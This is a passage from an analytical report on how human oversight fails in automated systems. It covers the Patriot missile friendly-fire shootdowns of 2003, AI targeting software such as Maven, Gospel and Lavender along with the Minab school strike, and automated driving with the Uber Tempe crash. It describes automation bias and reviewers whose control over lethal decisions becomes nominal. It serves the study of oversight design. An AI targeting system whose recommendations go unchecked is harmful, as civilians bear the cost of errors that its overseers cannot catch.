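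The battery could have recognised the Tornado by either of two codes. The aircraft did not respond to the encrypted code because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made that code harder to obtain. The missing equipment also weakened the human check, because the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.

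The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The figures may measure different things, for example the whole approach and the final decision. The difference matters because the British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms or threats specific to Iraq.

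The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

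After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". This safeguard failed on 2 April. The sequence below combines Hawley's account with the official findings in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

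1. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre.
3. The tactical director there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order caused an immediate launch. Two interceptors left the ground.
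5. An interceptor's own seeker looked for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

The order changed the system's default from not firing to firing unless someone stopped it. The director apparently expected to decide twice, first to prepare and then to fire, but the design combined both decisions in one command. Central Command's summary instead describes staff who had to launch quickly against an Iraqi missile. Whichever account is right, they were responding to a false track.

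Both batteries may have been reporting the same error, even if the second report looked like confirmation. Ding explains that Patriot radars could generate these "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

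### Three assumptions that failed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. The board's criticisms concerned friendly aircraft.

The assumption that identification signals would work proved wrong for the Tornado. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A working signal might not have saved the F/A-18, because the software was tracking a nonexistent missile.

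According to Hawley's 2007 report, developers had also assumed that crews would spot the software's mistakes and compensate for them, but never tested whether they could. This assumption failed in both shootdowns. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified objects, and Ding cites evidence that testers had identified the specific risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

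Training was supposed to supply the missing judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training but had not been prepared to doubt a classification. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot unit's tactical director either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

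The Defense Science Board also found that operating Patriot largely automatically suited heavy missile attacks, but not the 2003 campaign, which had 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles to engage. The table compares the 2003 figures with a hypothetical heavy attack in which the software makes the same number of fatal errors.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Invented heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 41,000 |
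| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 900 |
| Friendly aircraft engaged | 2 | 2 |
| Share of engagements that were mistakes | 18% | 0.2% |

Trusting the software would be far more reasonable in the second war than in the first, although the software is no better. A crew therefore cannot decide how much to trust a classification from a tested reliability figure alone. They also need to know how many friendly aircraft are flying for each enemy missile.

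### Hawley's investigation

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that vigilance was only part of the problem. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives two main causes. One was "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result and override its errors. During design and testing, they paid little explicit attention to what those leftover tasks were or whether anyone could perform them. The other was automation bias among the crews, who trusted the software uncritically.

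Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, which he did not publish until 2005. He says that specialists can predict the kinds of error such designs produce much better than how many will occur or when. He also criticises his own profession. Human-factors staff had assessed Patriot for about 20 years, mostly by checking displays and asking users for opinions, and had missed the crews' gradual loss of control. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew leaves the Army with "a de facto fully automated system".

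Ding puts more of the blame on procurement. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, settled the requirements early and put off most testing with users until changing the basic design was too expensive. He doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had little time or information. The British finding about waiting suggests that a better crew might have saved the Tornado, but that crew would have had to hold fire while what looked like a missile came toward them, despite training and rules that encouraged them to shoot.

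### The wider survey of air defence

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft. They argue that human control over particular targeting decisions has become "meaningless" (in this report's terms, nominal) in two senses. Operators often cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast and complex, and each new automated function has left them less to decide.

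Bode and Watts also argue that militaries have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to. They want international law to require that, for each targeting decision, operators understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, understand the situation around them, and can question the system's output. They also want a person to be able to abort the use of force.

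Some of their cases differ from the Patriot pattern. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, so more trust in the system might have helped. Ding partly blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out during combat. The launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was probably operating without its usual command and radar vehicles. Nobody has established how much control its operators had.

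Bode and Watts chose these cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often crews catch errors. A crew that correctly holds fire seldom prompts an inquiry. The cases do show that failures can occur with different manufacturers, armies and levels of automation. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes the same problems: operators have too little or too much to do, cannot follow a complex system, and may have only seconds to decide.

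### The case for machine speed

Supporters of automatic defence reply that requiring a person to approve each interception may guarantee that the incoming missile gets through. Patriot's critics largely accept this for heavy attacks. The Defense Science Board said that such attacks would need a largely automatic design, and Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once.

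After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the delay caused no deaths.

Prior control can preserve the system's speed, and the British inquiry suggests that it could have saved the Tornado. Officers could have narrowed the classification criteria to missiles that Iraq was known to have, or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. Neither measure would have required anyone to react within a minute. The Defense Science Board likewise recommended safe return corridors.

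But people had also set the criteria, routes and rules of engagement that failed in 2003. Limits set in advance work only if someone adapts them to the campaign and checks that each unit has received them. Automatic firing is also harder to justify against a single suspicious track than against a mass attack, and Patriot crews in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days.

### What changed afterwards

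The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. A software upgrade addressed other faults. The Army also tried out a larger command team in the battalion headquarters, because two people in a van could no longer manage the job. In a 2006 test, Hawley's team still found friendly-fire shootdowns "all-too-frequent".

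In response to the identification failure, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

Training changed less. By 2017, instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question a classification, but Hawley reported that courses were not substantially longer. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming expert, and similar errors still appeared when tests departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches. Writing on training for soldiers who monitor automated systems, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues describe such monitoring as "largely unaddressed" in air and missile defence.

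### What a design review could have asked

Reviewers in the 1990s could have put several questions to the project with the knowledge then available:

- What can the crew see that the software cannot? If the answer depends on a data link to headquarters, a battery without one needs stricter limits on firing.
- How long does it take to check a track with headquarters, including by radio relay, and is that shorter than the time before the crew must fire?
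- What does each command do in each mode? Trying "ready" with the system in automatic would have exposed the fault that killed White.
- Who must adjust the classification criteria before a campaign, and who confirms that every battery has the current identification codes?
- How often do ordinary crews reject a false track?

Answering the last question required an experiment. Testers could have inserted ghost tracks and friendly aircraft with dead transponders into exercises, without warning the crews, and recorded how often the crews fired. If crews had fired on most of them, the project could not have treated the human veto as a safeguard, and would have had to narrow the criteria or restrict the automatic mode before using Patriot in war.

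## Targeting software that is not classed as a weapon

In automatic mode, Patriot both classified a track and fired at it. A military decision-support system only sorts data and proposes or ranks options. A person then makes the decision, and another machine carries out the attack. In targeting, the system's output may be a label on a satellite image, a list of buildings to strike, or a ranking of the aircraft that could strike them.

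### From sensor data to a strike order

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 after years of drones recording more video than analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software works, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The last column of the table below adds how each step can weaken human judgement.

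| Step | What Maven does | What people do | Risk to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Puts sensor feeds and reports on one map (179 sources at Central Command in 2024) | Decide which sources to connect | Nobody misses a source that was never connected |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around possible targets | Confirm or correct the labels | Analysts check the boxes and ignore the rest of the image |
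| Choose a weapon | Ranks aircraft and other means by factors such as time, distance and fuel | Pick one | The ranking favours what is easy to measure |
| Strike and assess | Passes on the order and shows the result | Give the order and judge the effect | A label can lead to an attack within minutes |

Staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its evidence is about speed and staffing, and it gives no error rates.

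Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, makes a better case for the software. He says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes, and software cuts the collecting for each target from 97 minutes to 7. The analyst could then study one target for 93 minutes, which would leave much more room for human judgement, or handle ten targets and study each for 3 minutes, as before.

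Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, believes armies are mostly making the second choice. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that they use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

### Why the rules for autonomous weapons miss it

Decision-support software does not attack targets itself, and a person formally selects them, so it falls outside the usual definitions of autonomous weapons. Suppose Maven proposes a building, an officer accepts it after ten seconds, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an operator selected that target, regardless of how it was proposed, so the missile is not autonomous and the senior review for autonomous weapons does not apply.

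The UN expert group's definition covers components that operate together, so it could include targeting software connected to a missile launcher. But if a person must approve each launch, the combination falls outside the definition, even if that person approves every launch.

The legal duties that govern attacks still apply, but they do not specify what a software team should build. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons, means and methods of warfare under its Article 36. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, an engineer and a lawyer argue that targeting software could pass such a review and still contribute to unlawful attacks, because the danger often comes from the speed and scale at which an army uses it (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025).

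A system's purpose can also change after the review. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a new review.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. The Israeli military described them in statements in 2023 and 2024. Two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, investigated them in the same years, relying largely on anonymous intelligence officers.

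| | Israeli military | Press investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Helps produce targets quickly by making recommendations to an analyst, with the aim that they fully match the analyst's own identification | Marks buildings and other structures for attack |
| Lavender | Is a database for cross-checking intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack; analysts must examine each target independently | Marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants; officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male; about 10% of the marks were wrong |

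If the press figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Reviewing all 37,000 people it marked, at 20 seconds each, would take about 206 hours, which 26 officers could do in one eight-hour shift. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man, so the officers' control was close to nominal even though they were in the loop.

If the military's account is right, an analyst reached a separate judgement from separate evidence, which is a real check. Both accounts could be partly true if written orders required an independent examination but officers under pressure skipped it. Assaad and Dorsey accept the reports as evidence of technical inaccuracy and over-reliance, but add no data about review times or errors.

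The stated aim for Gospel, that analysts and the software should agree completely, is a poor one for a review process. It may lead the organisation to treat disagreement as a fault, although disagreement is the main thing a reviewer can contribute.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month. The time spent reviewing each target can't be calculated from the first day's average of about one strike every 86 seconds, because staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, and several teams can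 work at once.

On the first day, an American strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts differ. Four months later, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October, so what the public knows about the causes comes mainly from unnamed officials:

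- The US had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but others never saw it because the systems did not share data. This comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- In March, sources blamed people and not AI in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared old images with new ones.
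- Also in March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault. Claude, the language model that Anthropic makes, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon review had found outdated intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in AI, according to Vedomosti (2026). A partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staff cuts to the list.

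Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements can be true. If the software and the reviewer relied on the same old record, the reviewer could approve the target in good faith without noticing the error. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check another source, such as a recent image or the analyst's note.

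An earlier case shows how a detection can start an attack that nobody would otherwise have considered. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to work out who was in it during the raid, while most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound 300 metres away.

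Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven's arrival in Somalia in December 2017 reduced harm to civilians. This finding counts against claims that AI makes targeting more humane, but it doesn't show that the software caused any particular death. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted remains secret.

### A purchasing route with no checkpoint for oversight

The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. The Pentagon requires project offices to follow its Software Acquisition Pathway for most custom software. Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether this pathway would require projects to plan for human oversight in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

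They used Policy Scenario Analysis, in which the analyst invents a realistic project, takes it through each planning document and decision point, and records what the rules require staff to write or decide. Their main scenario involves "Targeting AI", a system that combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where the data link is weak or absent. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps, to separate problems specific to AI from general faults in the process.

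The analysis covered guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. Guidance counted as "explicit" if it gave staff a direct instruction, role, trigger or required content, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none. For Targeting AI, guidance was explicit on testing and partial on the other four subjects.

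The Pentagon has ethical principles and a responsible-AI strategy that call for accountability, limits on use, and ways to override or disengage a system. But the pathway doesn't require a project to apply them in a document, such as an oversight plan, or to pass a review based on them. A project can therefore move from planning to development before anyone has checked that operators will be able to override the system. This wasn't a problem for the flight-planning program, because planners can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures, but an operator who receives a probable target has no similar way to confirm it.

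Lugo and Davis recommend a separate AI branch of the pathway, with required content for oversight. Their list of documents that purchasing staff may use leaves out Directive 3000.09, so an office that follows the list may never see the Pentagon's main rule on human judgement in weapons.

The study is limited because both projects are invented, one analyst assigned all the ratings, and the analysis covers only written rules for planning. A good project office might write an oversight plan without being told to. Rating the guidance "partial" or "absent" is a matter of judgement, but anyone can read the pathway's text to confirm that the document and review are missing.

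### What designers can require

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit meant to fill this kind of gap. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled it from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. It covers nine stages in a system's life and applies to both weapons and decision-support software.

Before development, a project team should classify the system's role in the use of force, for example as analysing data, recognising patterns or recommending actions. It should then require more human intervention where the risk is higher, through cross-checks, limits on the speed of decisions, and ways to override the system or switch it off. This approach would cover Maven even though it is not a weapon.

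A speed limit is the easiest of these to express as a number. Suppose a headquarters requires an officer to spend 30 minutes on each proposed target. A thousand proposals a day would take 500 hours, or about 21 officers on duty at all times. With six on duty, the software should stop offering new targets after 288 each day. Designers can build that limit into the queue, so that a commander who wants more targets has to find more reviewers or openly lower the standard.

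Under the toolkit, designers should also show "what constitutes the digital signature that creates a target", meaning the data that led to the nomination. For Minab, a useful screen would have shown the dates of the last image and the last confirmation that the building was military. Later stages call for testing whether users understand the display, training them to question its output, and logging the targeting process. The specialists' advice is sensible, but the project did not test whether following it reduces errors. The project also leaves each army to set its own risk thresholds.

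Assaad and Dorsey propose a framework with three layers. The first follows development: planners identify legal duties, designers require outputs that people can explain and audit, developers test for legal compliance as well as technical performance, and operators learn the software and their legal responsibilities. The second follows the targeting process, where people must be able to question the software when they develop a target, validate it, attack it and assess the result. The third is legal review, which armies would repeat when the software or its use changes. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into such software, so the design must leave a commander time to judge proportionality.

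Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is broad enough to cover targeting software because it applies to AI throughout defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. A British version of Maven would therefore fall under it from the start. The publication requires teams to assess ethical risks during a system's life, and each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. These duties are general, so a project would still have to work out how many minutes a reviewer needs.

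More software may also be part of the remedy. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A program could compare old and new images of every listed site, which no staff has time to do by hand. It would be safest if it could put a target on hold but never add or clear one, because a false alarm would then only delay an attack. Reviewers might still check less carefully when the program finds no change, so they would need to know how often it misses one.

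These measures aim to prevent errors, but an army also needs a rule for what to do after one. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Without a pause, the next day's targets could come from the same outdated database.

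### Is a person who decides enough?

One position is that control is sufficient if a person makes the decision. The law already holds commanders responsible, and treating software as the decision-maker might give them an excuse. Human staff filtered information and supplied bad target lists long before AI, and the old record at Minab was a human failure. Scrutinizing every tool that influences an attack as closely as a weapon would also be impractical, because the rules would then cover maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets.

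The opposing position is that recommending a target is a critical function, like selecting or engaging one. A reviewer can reject a bad proposal but can't easily notice a better option the software left out, or a fact missing from its database. These omissions are even harder to notice when there are many proposals to review. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

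A commander can be fully responsible for a mistaken attack without having had a realistic chance of spotting the mistake. The first position therefore explains who should answer for a strike better than it shows that approval makes a wrongful strike less likely. How much approval helps depends on how many bad proposals reviewers catch, which an army can measure. For example, if software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers approve all 90 correct ones, the protection depends on how many of the 10 they reject.

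| Wrong proposals that reviewers catch | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 91 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 of 10 | 95 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 1 of 10 | 99 | 9 | 9.1% |

The software and the approval button are the same in every row. In the last row, approval removes hardly any of the error, so the army effectively attacks whomever the software recommends.

The evidence favours treating a recommendation as critical when it puts a particular person or place on a target list and the reviewer relies on the same data as the software. This definition would exclude weather forecasts and Maven's fuel calculations. Software that makes critical recommendations would still be allowed, but the project would have to pass a review of its oversight plan and test its reviewers with planted errors, as Patriot's testers could have done with false tracks. Some of the planted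 errors should be sites like Minab, where the record is out of date and every screen shows the same outdated information.

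## Automated cars: counting on a driver to prevent a crash

An army can plant errors to find out how many bad targets its reviewers catch. Carmakers similarly need to know how many drivers could avert an accident, and they use the answer during design. Under ISO 26262, their main standard for the safety of car electronics, the requirements for the electronics are less strict when more drivers could avert the accident.

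### Grading a hazard by what drivers can do

Engineers pair a malfunction, such as brakes that don't respond, with a driving situation in which it would matter. They then grade the combination on three scales.

| Severity of the injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| S1: light or moderate | E1: very rare | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avert the harm |
| S2: severe, survival probable | E2: under 1% of driving time | C2: 90% to 99% could |
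| S3: life-threatening or fatal | E3: 1% to 10% | C3: fewer than 90% could |
| | E4: over 10% | |

Exposure measures how common the situation is, not how often the part fails. Each scale has a class 0, for hazards that injure nobody, almost never arise or are easy for anyone to handle. The other classes together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the most demanding). QM means ordinary quality management is enough.

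| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 or E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

The three class numbers add up to 7 for level A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. The Pentagon's grading matrix, by comparison, combines severity with how much control the software has.

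Suppose a car is following traffic on a motorway under automatic speed control, and a fault stops it from braking when the car ahead slows down. The collision could kill (S3), and following another car takes up more than a tenth of driving time (E4). If the driver is watching the road and 99 out of 100 drivers would brake in time, the hazard is C1 and the function needs level B. If the carmaker instead lets drivers read e-mail, and only 80 out of 100 would brake in time, the hazard becomes C3 and the function needs level D, although the fault and the traffic are the same. The target for dangerous random hardware failures then tightens from one in 10 million hours to one in 100 million.

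Designers may therefore be tempted to rate controllability optimistically, and a C1 rating is hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers cope, a test needs 29 drivers and no failures, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. Showing the same for 99% of drivers takes 299 without a failure. A project that claims C1 based on a few dozen test drives is relying mostly on judgement.

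### Who takes over when the car cannot cope

SAE J3016, a classification from the engineers' association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. Designers can use the levels to identify the fallback, meaning who must act when the system reaches its limits. Carmakers often present the levels as a ranking of how advanced a car is, which is less useful to a designer.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Fallback |
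|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, possibly without warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | A "fallback-ready user", after a request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions | System | System, which brings the car to a safe state |
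| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | System | System |

At level 2, the driver is on the loop and has to notice trouble unaided. At level 3, the user may look away but must stay able to take over. Under the UN rule on driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), assistance systems never replace the driver, and only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving.

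Levels 2 and 3 take away most of the driver's work but still need the driver in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research on this arrangement and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They also get worse as failures become rarer, so a more reliable system can lead to more crashes. To use invented figures, if a system fails 100 times per million kilometres and the driver misses 2% of the failures, there are 2 crashes. If a better system fails only 10 times but a more complacent driver misses 30% of the failures, there are 3.

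Supporters of driver assistance can argue that a driver and an automated system, though both imperfect, are a better safeguard together than either is alone. That is true as long as the driver keeps paying attention, so designers have to measure attention after months of uneventful use as well as on the first day.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing was driving itself around an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old pedestrian, whom Fortune (2019) identifies as Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car struck and killed her at 39 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

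| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
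| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions. But it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crossing.

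Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking too abruptly, the software waited. During that second, it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. The car covered about 19 metres in that time. After the pause, the software would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the crash entirely, not just to make the impact less severe.

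The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have acted earlier, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

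That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, watch the road and the system, and report unusual events on a tablet. Instead she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

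The operator spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving. She therefore had about a 66% chance of looking up when a hazard appeared at a random moment, far below the 90% that separates C2 from C3. ISO 26262 grades drivers in general rather than one person, but Uber could have estimated this figure for all its operators from its camera recordings of them, which supervisors rarely reviewed. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, after giving operators the tablet.

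The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and handling of operators' complacency as contributing factors. Arizona's rules had also relied heavily on having someone in the seat. Under an order of 1 March 2018, only companies testing cars without an operator aboard had to declare in writing that the cars could reach a safe state after a failure.

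The car reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so an analysis under it could have missed the whole sequence. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation.

### How long drivers need

At level 3, the central design figure is the time budget, the interval between the car's request that the driver take over and the point where the system can no longer drive. Researchers compare it with takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

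*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology.

Each participant took over nine times at 100 km/h. Each request to take over interrupted a memory task and came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also used nine takeovers in a Delft simulator. Its scenarios varied the traffic and the side task, and all requests came on straight roads. Participants in such experiments know that a request will come within a minute, whereas a commuter may have gone weeks without one.

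Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of the results they tabulate show what makes a difference:

| Experiment | Conditions compared | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with no side task | Light traffic / heavy traffic | 2.58 s / 3.52 s |
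| Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers on the phone | Light traffic / heavy traffic | 2.76 s / 3.66 s |
| Li and colleagues (2018), drivers reading | Younger / older | 3.61 s / 4.33 s |
| Yoon and colleagues (2019), drivers watching a video | Visual alert / visual alert with vibration | 2.42 s / 1.88 s |

In Körber's experiment, traffic affected takeovers more than a phone call did, and there was no significant difference between age groups. Simulator results may not carry over to the road. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average.

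Average takeover times are a poor basis for a design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Experiments have often given drivers 7 seconds to take over, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 233 metres. Among the older drivers who were reading in Li's study, the standard deviation was 1.84 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 8 seconds just to make the first input, and the car would already have passed the system's limit.

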